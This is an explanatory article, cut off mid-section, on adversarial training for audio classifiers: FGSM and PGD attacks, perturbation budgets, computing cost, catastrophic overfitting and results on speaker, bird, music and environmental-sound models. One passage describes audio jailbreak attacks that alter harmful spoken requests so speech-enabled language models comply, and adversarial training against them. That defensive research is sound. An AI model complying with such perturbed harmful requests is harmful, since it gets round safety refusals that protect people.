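# Adversarial training for audio classifiers: its cost, how well its examples match real attacks, and how it fares against unseen attacks

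## How adversarial training works on sound

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some of the inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method on images in the 2010s and later applied it to sound. They have used it on models that name the source of a noise (a siren, a dog), recognise a speaker by voice, identify a bird by its song, or decide whether a speech recording comes from a real person or a synthesiser (deepfake detectors).

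Adversarial training is usually motivated by security. An attacker can sometimes pass as another speaker by changing a recording in a way that a listener barely notices. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, counted adversarial training among the strongest defences then known. But it multiplies training time, its artificial examples may differ greatly from real attacks, and the robustness it gives may not extend beyond the kind of attack used in training.

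### What the classifier takes in

A digital recording is a list of numbers called the waveform. Each number, called a sample, is the level of the microphone signal at one instant, and software commonly scales the samples to between −1 and 1. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a four-second clip has 64,000 samples.

Many classifiers convert this list into a spectrogram first. The conversion cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and works out how much energy each window holds at each frequency, which gives a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. For a waveform a, a window function H placed at time m, and a frequency ω, the value in the grid is

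S(m, ω) = | Σₙ a[n] · H[n − m] · e^(−jωn) |²

In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) used windows of 2,048 samples to produce grids of 1,568 by 768 values, which they gave to networks designed for images. A mel spectrogram is smaller because it adds neighbouring frequencies together into a limited number of bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly imitating human hearing, and their values are usually then put on a logarithmic scale. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress the bands further.

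A neural network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to change each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Extending the same calculation back to the input gives one number per audio sample, which is how fast the loss would rise if that sample's value increased slightly. An attacker who has these numbers can tell whether to raise or lower each sample to increase the loss.

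To reach the waveform, gradients have to pass back through the spectrogram. *Did you hear that?* (2018) treated the MFCC stages as impossible to differentiate and looked for adversarial noise with a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error search that needs no gradient. Carlini and Wagner, in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), wrote the MFCC calculation in a differentiable form and optimised the entire waveform, according to *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018). Jati, Hsu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), also made their speaker model differentiable, with a fixed log-mel stage in front of a small convolutional network, so that gradients reach the audio samples.

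Alfonso Sallo and colleagues instead altered the spectrogram itself. This is easier, but to play the result through a loudspeaker, an attacker must first convert the spectrogram back into a waveform, which requires the phase that the squared magnitude in the formula discarded. Jati and colleagues consider changes to the waveform more realistic. The sizes of the two kinds of change can't be compared directly, so a change of 0.002 to a waveform sample is not equivalent to a change of 0.002 to a spectrogram value.

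### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as a chosen speaker's name.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an input x with correct label y, a network with weights θ and a loss L, it computes

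x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so each sample moves up or down by ε, or doesn't change if its gradient is exactly zero. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make.

The simplest illustration of why such small changes do so much damage is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, pushing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε · m · n. For one second of sound with 16,000 samples and ε = 0.002, that is 32m. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, random pushes typically move the sum by about ε · m · √n, or 0.25m, over a hundred times less. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same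 effect to appear.

This is also why training on ordinary noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. In their tests on handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with two kinds of random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while adversarial training cut the rate to 17.9%.

FGSM takes a single step, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its designers wanted speed and not the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

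xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the result back within the budget. With a limit of ε on each sample, the projection clips any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. Jati and colleagues attacked their models with PGD-100 and a step of ε/5. A sample that starts at its original value and always moves the same way would reach the limit after five steps, and the attack uses the remaining steps to revise directions. Some papers print this formula with the gradient at the original x, which would make every step point the same way. The method needs the gradient at the current point xₖ, as in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

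PGD can use a loss other than the classification loss. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) used one version that attacks a model's output and another that attacks its embedding, the internal list of features from which the model derives its answer. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Jati and colleagues and Alfonso Sallo and colleagues both included in their tests, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas PGD looks for the most harmful change of a given size.

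### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into one expression:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation in the expression is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest for a given recording and the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data (the E).

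For each small batch of recordings, adversarial training runs FGSM or PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered recordings with their original labels, and updates the weights. It can't prepare the altered recordings once and reuse them, because they are made to fool the current weights, which change with each update. Each attack step needs its own pass through the network, so adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training.

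Most versions mix in unaltered recordings:

loss = (1 − w) · L(θ, x, y) + w · L(θ, x′, y)

Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial samples equal weight in training. Jati and colleagues did the same by making each batch half clean and half adversarial. The clean samples are meant to keep the model accurate on ordinary recordings.

If the inner maximisation were exact and the loss were small for every recording, no change within the budget could fool the classifier on those recordings. But PGD only finds a change that gives a high loss, with no proof that it gives the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That is decent evidence for the small images they used,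 which have a few thousand numbers at most, but one second of speech has 16,000.

The one-step shortcut, FGSM training, is less safe because it can lead to gradient masking, where the gradient near each input points in a harmless direction while damaging changes remain close by in other directions. The model then looks robust to FGSM but is vulnerable to nearly any stronger attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore warn against using FGSM as the only test, and against testing only with the attack used in training, however strong that attack is.

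### How big is a change of 0.002?

The budget needs a unit, and two norms are common. The L-infinity norm of a change is its largest absolute value at any single sample. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared values. Work on audio adds the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the change with the recording it sits on. In decibels,

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( RMS of the recording / RMS of the change )

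where RMS, the root mean square, is a kind of average size.

Jati and colleagues set ε at 0.002 because this gave their FGSM and PGD examples an SNR of about 30 dB. Changing every sample by 0.002, up or down, produces a perturbation with an RMS of 0.002. At 30 dB, the recording's RMS is 10^(30/20), or about 31.6, times that of the perturbation. The recording must then have an RMS of about 0.002 × 31.6 = 0.063 on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, which is a plausible level for speech.

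The 30 dB is an average over the clip, though. In a pause where the recording's own RMS falls to 0.002, the SNR is 0 dB, so the added noise is as loud as the recording. A fixed L-infinity budget allows more noise relative to the signal in quiet passages than in loud ones, even though listeners notice noise most easily in quiet passages.

The L2 norm of the same change grows with the length of the clip. It is 0.002 × √16,000 ≈ 0.25 for one second and twice that for four seconds. Under an L2 limit of 0.25, an attacker could add a single click of height 0.25, more than a hundred times the L-infinity limit, so a classifier that resists attacks limited in one norm may not resist attacks limited in the other.

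Neither norm measures what people hear, and real attackers don't have to stay within a limit on either. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. However, a model that withstands small bounded changes may still fail against realistic attacks, so these tests can't establish that a defence will work in practice.

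### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. One black-box method estimates the gradient from many queries. Another, the transfer attack, builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, because these often fool the target too.

An adaptive attack is tuned to the defended model using knowledge of how the defence works. An attacker with white-box access to all the weights can still run a standard attack with default settings, which is not adaptive. The difference is large in practice. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, even though the designers of almost all of them had included an adaptive evaluation. They also found that combining a new defence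 with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. They blame weak training attacks, because a model trained with an attack that doesn't reliably find adversarial examples will not resist a stronger one.

Some quick checks can reveal a bad evaluation. Carlini and colleagues recommend verifying that attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one, that a larger perturbation budget always helps the attacker, and that a very large budget reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, gradient masking is the likely reason.

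Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs altered by a stated attack. The figure means very little without the attack's name, budget and number of steps. It is also an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it.

Studies of deepfake detectors usually report an equal error rate (EER) instead. A detector gives each recording a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which speech counts as real. A stricter threshold rejects more real speech, and a laxer one accepts more synthetic speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two error rates are equal. At an EER of 5%, the detector accepts 5% of synthetic recordings and rejects 5% of real ones. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

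The EER may not reflect the effect of an attack, because its threshold comes from the test recordings themselves. If an alteration shifts the scores of real and synthetic speech by the same amount, the EER does not change, but a deployed detector whose operator had already fixed the threshold would start to make mistakes.

### In what sense an attack is unseen

Kang and colleagues introduced the term "unforeseen attack" for attacks unknown to the designer of a defence. Later authors used it loosely. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines it strictly, calling an attacker unforeseen only if the changes available to them at test time include all those allowed in training, plus others. This definition is clear but too narrow for audio, where many of the interesting tests use changes that overlap only partly, or not at all, with those used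 in training. A looser scale, from attacks near those used in training to attacks far from them, is more useful.

| What differs at test time | Example | Did training allow such changes? |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | PGD-10 in training, PGD-100 in the test | Yes |
| A larger budget | ε of 0.002 in training, 0.005 in the test | Only the smaller ones |
| Another norm | L-infinity in training, L2 in the test | Some, depending on the two budgets |
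| Another operation | Filtering the sound or deleting parts of it | Hardly any |
| Another physical path | Playing the sound through a loudspeaker in a room and recording it again | Hardly any |
| Other source data | Speech from a new synthesiser, birds from a new recording site | The question does not apply |

An attack with more PGD steps only searches the same set of allowed perturbations more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps, so a well-trained model should lose little accuracy when steps are added. A large drop would suggest that the training attack was too weak.

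Testing too narrow a range of distortion budgets can make a model look more robust than it is. Kang and colleagues trained an image model against L2 changes and then attacked it by warping the images. The model seemed robust to small distortions, but not to larger ones.

Operations other than adding noise can change a waveform more than the sound suggests. Halving the volume leaves the content intact and the speaker recognizable, but the change amounts to half the recording, an SNR of 6 dB. For the speech in the example above, that is an RMS of about 0.032, some sixteen times the budget of 0.002. Filters act the same way, but turn down only some frequencies. Training on small added noise never produces examples close to these inputs.

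Results from image classifiers give some idea of what to expect with audio. Kang and colleagues tested their models on six attacks absent from training, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. They expressed accuracy as a percentage of what training directly on each attack would achieve. An ordinary model averaged 14.0, and L-infinity training at a moderate budget raised this to 42.3. At eight times that budget, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the six unseen attacks fell to 31.8. Training against one kind of change helped against others until it became too specialised.

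Dai and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They define the variation of a model's features as the largest distance that the allowed changes can move them, averaged over the data. They prove that, for suitably smooth classifiers and losses, the extra loss under an unforeseen attacker is at most a constant times the variation under that attacker's changes. Nobody can measure this variation during training, because the attacker's changes are still unknown. Developers can measure the variation under the changes used in training, but this is informative only if it is linked to the variation under the attacker's changes.

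In a physical attack, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone before it reaches the model. Each of them alters the sound, which can also hinder the attacker. Carlini and Wagner assumed that their examples would go directly into a speech-to-text model as files. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reports that these examples worked every time under that condition, but never over the air. Carlini and Wagner's attack did not account for the room, so its failure is not evidence that a model would withstand an attack that did.

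Recordings from a different source may not have been altered by anyone, but they come from a different place or machine than the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. Of the unseen conditions, it has the least in common with the training attack. That does not make it the hardest test, because no one is searching for the worst case. A model may correctly classify bird recordings from a new forest and still fail against PGD at a slightly larger budget. In deepfake detection, however, the forger picks the synthesiser, so a change of source can itself be the attack.

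## Why adversarial training takes so much computing

An obvious answer to unseen attacks is to train on more kinds of attack, and on stronger ones. The main obstacle is computing time.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which computes the model's answers and the loss for a batch of recordings, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass to get the gradient for the recording as altered so far. PGD-K training therefore needs K pairs of passes to make the examples and one more pair to update the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that this takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training.

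With K = 10, each training step takes eleven pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one, so a one-day training run could take eleven days. The ten attack steps must run in sequence because each starts from the previous one's result.

Mixing in clean recordings can lower or raise the number of pairs of passes per recording. If half the recordings in each batch stay clean, the average is (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 pairs. If the network trains on every recording twice, once clean and once altered, the count is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) counts one-step attacks on images in the same way, with two pairs for an altered image and one for a clean image.

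Measured times roughly agree. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One epoch (a full run through the training data) took 13.08 seconds with a method that computes one gradient per batch, as ordinary training does, and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7, 8.0 times as long.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement for speech in *TransferBreaker*. They fine-tuned two public speech-recognition models on about 30 hours of Polish, using a single consumer graphics card. Adversarial training with ten steps raised the time per epoch from 0.42 to 2.91 hours for Whisper-Medium and from 0.14 to 1.00 hours for wav2vec2-large. Both models took about seven times as long, well below the eleven times expected if each attack step took as much work as a normal training step. This is probably because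 an attack step needs gradients only for the input, so software can skip the gradients for the weights. If that saves a third of the work in each attack step, the total is 10 × 2/3 + 1, or about 7.7 times the work of normal training.

Adversarial training needs little extra memory, because each attack step can reuse the memory used by the one before. Peak memory for Whisper-Medium rose from 17.2 to 18.9 GB. Once trained, the model runs as fast as any other with the same architecture. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* lists this lack of extra computation at inference among the method's advantages.

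### What audio adds

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a four-second clip has 64,000 and each spectrogram used by Alfonso Sallo and colleagues has about 1.2 million. The computing needed grows in proportion to input size in a convolutional network, and with the square of the sequence length in a transformer's attention layers. Longer inputs therefore make each pass take more computing, though they don't change the factor of K + 1.

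Audio developers often save computing by calculating all the spectrograms once and storing them on disk. They can't do this when the attack alters the waveform, because the waveform changes at every step of the attack. The software has to recompute the spectrogram each time, then carry the gradient back through that calculation.

Adversarial training increases computing much more when the classifier uses a pretrained encoder, a big network already trained on large amounts of sound. In ordinary training, a developer can leave the encoder's weights fixed, run each recording through it once, store the output, and train a small classifier on the stored outputs. Adversarial training has to run the encoder forwards and backwards at every attack step. Suppose a backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much computing as a forward pass. PGD-10 then needs 21 encoder passes per recording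 in each epoch, 20 for the attack and one for the update. Over ten epochs that is 210 passes, compared with one when the outputs are stored. The K + 1 rule understates this increase because it assumes that ordinary training runs the whole network for every update.

### Why realistic examples cost more

An attacker who plays a recording through a loudspeaker doesn't know exactly how the room will change it. A change that works in one simulated room may fail in another. Expectation over transformation deals with this by averaging the gradient over R random versions of the playback:

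g = (1/R) · Σᵣ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵣ(x), y)

Each tᵣ is one random transformation of the sound. It might simulate a room's echoes, background noise and the frequency response of a cheap microphone. PGD then takes the sign of g instead of the sign of a single gradient, which favours changes that raise the classifier's loss in most of the simulated rooms.

Each random version needs its own pair of passes, so K steps take K × R pairs, plus one for the update. With K = 10 and R = 20, the total is 201 pairs, and a one-day training run grows to more than six months. A graphics card with enough memory can process several rooms at once, which shortens the run but doesn't reduce the computation. Drawing one new room at each step does reduce it, to K pairs plus the update. The averaging then happens across the steps, and the gradients are noisier.

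Codecs, the programs that compress speech for phone calls and music for streaming, cause a different problem because they round numbers. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. The usual solution is backward pass differentiable approximation, which Alfonso Sallo and colleagues mention as a threat to defences that hide their gradients. The attack runs the real codec in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack may need more steps. Without a good approximation of the codec, an attacker has to estimate the gradient by trying out changes, which can take a very large number of forward passes when there are 64,000 samples to adjust.

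Nafez and colleagues measured how long it takes to train a speech recogniser against one kind of attacker, who has the public version of the model and wants to fool a company's private, fine-tuned copy. Their method makes some training examples with gradients from the public model and others with gradients from both models. An epoch with Whisper-Medium took 5.20 hours, over twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

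That figure already includes a saving, because the method picks one of the two kinds of example at random for each update. Using both kinds every time nearly doubled the total for four epochs, from 20.8 to 40.5 hours, but reduced the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) under attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%.

### What audio researchers could afford

The computing needed for adversarial training has influenced which attacks audio researchers train on, and it depends on the amount of audio processed as well as the size of the network. Jati and colleagues note that PGD adversarial training was too slow for them to use more than ten steps. Their speaker model had only 219,000 trainable parameters, but they trained it for 30 epochs on about 90 hours of speech, or 2,700 hours of audio in all. In 2026, Nafez and colleagues could use ten steps on far larger models,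 partly because they needed only four epochs on 30 hours of audio, or 120 hours in all.

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues chose FGSM for training because a more demanding attack would be "very time-consuming and memory prohibitive in practice". They had 48 combinations of network, sound representation and dataset to train on two graphics cards. Their concern about time is plausible, since Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 1,500 iterations at each of several settings in their tests, and using it in training would have multiplied the work over a thousandfold. Memory is a weaker argument against PGD, because its steps can reuse the same memory. PGD with a few steps would have taken more computing than FGSM but less than the attacks they ruled out.

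Adversarial training is still slow on newer hardware. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (ICASSP 2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues trained sound classifiers against filters that turn frequency bands up or down. This took up to ten times as long as ordinary training on NVIDIA H100 data-centre cards. Their filter for the transformer model has only 128 adjustable numbers, but this doesn't reduce the number of passes, since every step still runs through the whole network.

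They saw the largest increases on their two larger datasets and attribute this to the number of attacks run on every batch. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary training also takes longer on a larger dataset, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Another possible cause is that their attack stops as soon as it fools the model, so it uses more of the permitted steps as the model becomes harder to fool. They don't report how many steps they permit, so readers can't compare the tenfold figure with the K + 1 rule.

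Models that handle sound and video together have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that attacking many time steps in both streams takes so much computation that it hinders training with strong attacks. The paper recommends applying a single change across all time steps, but acknowledges that training still needs strong attacks.

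Speech language models, which take a spoken question and write an answer, are larger still. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues name computational complexity as one reason few people had tried adversarial training on them. The attack alters a harmful spoken request so that the model complies instead of refusing. Alexos and colleagues used 30 attack steps for a smaller model and 50 for a larger one, but only on 4 hours of harmful questions. They alternated this adversarial training with epochs of ordinary training on up to 150 hours of harmless questions.

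With 50 steps, restricting the attack in this way cuts the computing from 51 times that of ordinary training to 2.3 times. The 4 attacked hours need as many passes as 4 × 51 = 204 hours of ordinary training. Adding the 150 harmless hours gives 354, compared with 154 for the same data without any attack.

The larger model then gave safe answers to 71.2% of attacked questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training, though the test had only 66 questions. Alexos and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. This reduces the computing needed to update the weights, but the attack still has to pass through the entire model.

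### Free and fast adversarial training

In ordinary PGD training, the backward passes that build an example contribute nothing to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues proposed using each backward pass twice, and called the result "free" adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. Add the current change δ to the batch and run one forward and one backward pass, keeping the gradients for both the weights and the input.
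2. Use the weight gradients to update the network.
3. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch as a starting point.

The method divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD-7. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, lower than the 95.0% for ordinary training and 87.3% for PGD-7, and it fell further as m increased.

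Wong and colleagues doubted that a change made for one batch would suit the next. They suspected that free training works mainly because δ starts somewhere other than zero. Their "fast" method therefore starts δ at a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step of 1.25 ε, clips the result and updates the weights. This needs two pairs of passes per batch. They compared how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD:

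| Method | Pairs of passes per batch | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 80, counting repeats | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Fast | 2 | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

Free training had the cheapest epochs but needed so many of them that it saved no time over PGD-7.

The six minutes is far less than the 4,966 minutes that Wong and colleagues calculated for the original PGD-7 code on their hardware, but most of that gap comes from a different network, a shorter training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Those changes alone cut PGD-7 to 17.49 minutes, and changing the attack made training another 2.8 times faster. PGD-7 also did better when it ran for longer, reaching 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best fast model in the same comparison reached 46.1%. An audio developer could use the shorter schedule and lower precision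 with any attack.

Starting from a trained model saves more computing. Suppose ordinary training takes 100 epochs and ten epochs of PGD-10 follow. The total is 100 + 10 × 11 = 210 units of work, compared with 1,100 for 100 epochs of PGD-10. Nafez and colleagues started from trained models, as did Alexos and colleagues. But the protection can be modest. After standard adversarial fine-tuning, Whisper-Medium still had a word error rate of 57.0% on Polish under a white-box attack.

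Nafez and colleagues also tested training on examples made only against the public base model, whose weights never change. A developer could in principle make these examples once and store them, which would avoid most of the computing. But the model would then learn to resist attacks on a different network. The model trained this way had a word error rate of 65.8% under the same white-box attack.

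### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero while the model still resists the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. When they started δ at zero instead of at a random point, the final model had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

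Wong and colleagues thought the training examples were too uniform. FGSM from a zero start moves nearly every input value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this idea with a version of PGD-10 without that variety. The modified version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, the same as standard PGD-10 within the margin of error, so variety can't be the main factor.

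That paper's explanation is that a random start makes the changes shorter on average. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line near the input, an approximation that is more accurate over short distances. If so, a random start should stop helping once the budget is large enough, and the paper found that the collapse did return at larger budgets.

Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a model was trained with plain FGSM, and whenever it collapsed, switching to PGD for a few batches restored its robustness.

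Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. In their view, the network learns to recognise traces of the FGSM change itself. They propose repairing a collapsed model with ordinary fine-tuning, or limiting unusually large weights during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift that doesn't show up in the training loss.

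Methods for preventing the collapse have improved faster than explanations of why it happens. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tested more than twenty fast methods on the same image networks with the same training settings. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the random-start FGSM method averaged 43.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. LIET, a newer one-step method that removes label information during training to prevent the collapse, reached 50.0% with very little variation, and training took 2,605 seconds.

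Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but that depends on which version of PGD they compare with. LIET easily beat their plain PGD model, which reached 44.3%. When PGD training also averaged the weights over time, as their other methods did, it reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds. LIET came within about half a point of that in 37% of the time, which is still a good trade-off. Some remedies took far longer than LIET. GradAlign, which penalises gradients that point in different directions at neighbouring inputs, took 5,612 seconds and reached 48.0%.

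All of these comparisons use images, so an audio developer can't assume that the same settings will prevent a collapse. Jati and colleagues' FGSM-trained speaker model fell to 0% accuracy under PGD-100, but it also did badly against FGSM itself, which is unusual for a collapse. Checking for a collapse takes little computing. In one-step training, a hundred batches take 200 pairs of passes, and testing one extra batch with PGD-10 adds about 5%.

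## Environmental sounds: one-step training on spectrograms

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes an early test of one-step training in audio. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise ten genres of Latin music, then trained new copies on adversarial examples. The new copies were about as easy to fool as the originals.

They tried two kinds of network. The simpler one processed one spectrogram column at a time, covering 46 milliseconds of sound, and they averaged its outputs over the recording. The other, a convolutional network, processed 100 columns together, or about 2.35 seconds. For training, they altered each spectrogram with a single gradient step toward a randomly chosen genre, because their test attack took many steps and was too slow to use over 50 to 200 epochs. The test attack stopped once the network predicted a wrong genre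 with at least 50% confidence.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single column | Ordinary | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Single column | Adversarial | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The accuracies under attack are a poor measure of the defence, because the attack was practically unlimited. Its SNR limit of −300 dB allowed a change with 10¹⁵ times the amplitude of the music. The size of the change needed to fool each network is more informative. For the single-column network, it was about 16% (1.3 dB) larger after adversarial training, which is small compared with the variation between recordings (a standard deviation of around 5 dB). For the convolutional network, it was very slightly smaller after training.

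Kereliuk and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are more robust. But an attack with no real limit should be able to push accuracy to or below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten genres. The remaining 21% accuracy suggests that the attack sometimes got stuck, so part of the convolutional network's advantage may come from a weak attack.

They suspected that adversarial examples are so densely packed in a space with this many dimensions that training on a few of them doesn't help against the rest. A simpler possible explanation is that the training attack differed from the test attack, although they describe the networks as no more resilient to "the same adversary". The training attack took one step instead of many and left out a stage that turns the altered spectrogram back into sound. They also updated the weights on altered spectrograms alone, which may explain some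 of the lost clean accuracy.

### Spectrograms that match no sound

The stage missing from training deals with the fact that many grids of positive numbers are not the spectrogram of any sound. Images don't have this problem, because any grid of pixel values within the allowed range is a picture.

The cause is the overlap between windows. Kereliuk and colleagues used windows of 1,024 samples, each starting 512 samples after the one before, so nearly every sample falls in two windows. Suppose an attacker sets one column of the spectrogram to zero and leaves its neighbours unchanged. A column can be zero only if the sound is silent throughout its window. But half of that window is shared with the previous column and half with the next, so silencing it will almost always change those columns too. The attacker's spectrogram is therefore almost always one that no recording would produce.

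Each new window adds 512 samples of sound, but its full transform, with magnitudes and phases, holds 1,024 independent numbers. An attacker can therefore choose only about half of them freely.

In their test attack, Kereliuk and colleagues handled this by repeating four steps:

1. Change the magnitudes in the direction given by the gradient, and set any that fall below zero to zero.
2. Attach the phases of the original recording and convert the result into a waveform. Where overlapping windows disagree, the conversion blends them.
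3. Compute the spectrogram of this waveform. It may differ from the grid in step 1, but it belongs to a real sound.
4. If the change is larger than the SNR limit allows, mix in enough of the original spectrogram to bring it back within the limit.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one round of the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard method for recovering sound from magnitudes. Kereliuk and colleagues found that one round per attack step was enough.

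The attack still worked when it had to produce real sound. In another test, Kereliuk and colleagues attacked a single classifier trained on a different ten-genre dataset, trying to make it give each of ten music excerpts every genre label in turn. They succeeded in almost every case, with an average SNR of 34.5 dB when they required 50% confidence. They could hear the changes, but the distortion was minor and the pitches, rhythm and lyrics stayed the same.

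### Forty-eight models trained with FGSM

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues tried one-step training again in 2020, on a larger scale and with environmental sounds from two public datasets. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, including animal noises and household sounds, and UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes, such as sirens and drilling. They trained a model for every combination of the two datasets, six image networks and four types of spectrogram, which gave the 48 models mentioned earlier.

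The most accurate network before adversarial training was ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers. Its input combined a discrete wavelet transform of each clip with a tonnetz chromagram. The transform measures high pitches over short stretches of time and low pitches over long ones, and the chromagram summarises the harmonic relations between the notes present.

They trained with FGSM to save time and tested with six attacks, which included targeted and untargeted, white-box and black-box methods. They report the loss of clean accuracy, how often attacks succeeded with and without a budget, and how large a change the attacks needed.

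Clean accuracy fell by between 6.89 and 29.12, which the paper calls both a "percentage drop" and a "drop ratio", so the figures could be percentage points or percentages of the original accuracy. For a model that started at 90%, the largest drop would leave 60.9% in the first case and 63.8% in the second. For one that started at 70%, it would leave 40.9% or 49.6%. Either way, some models lost so much accuracy that few people would want to use them.

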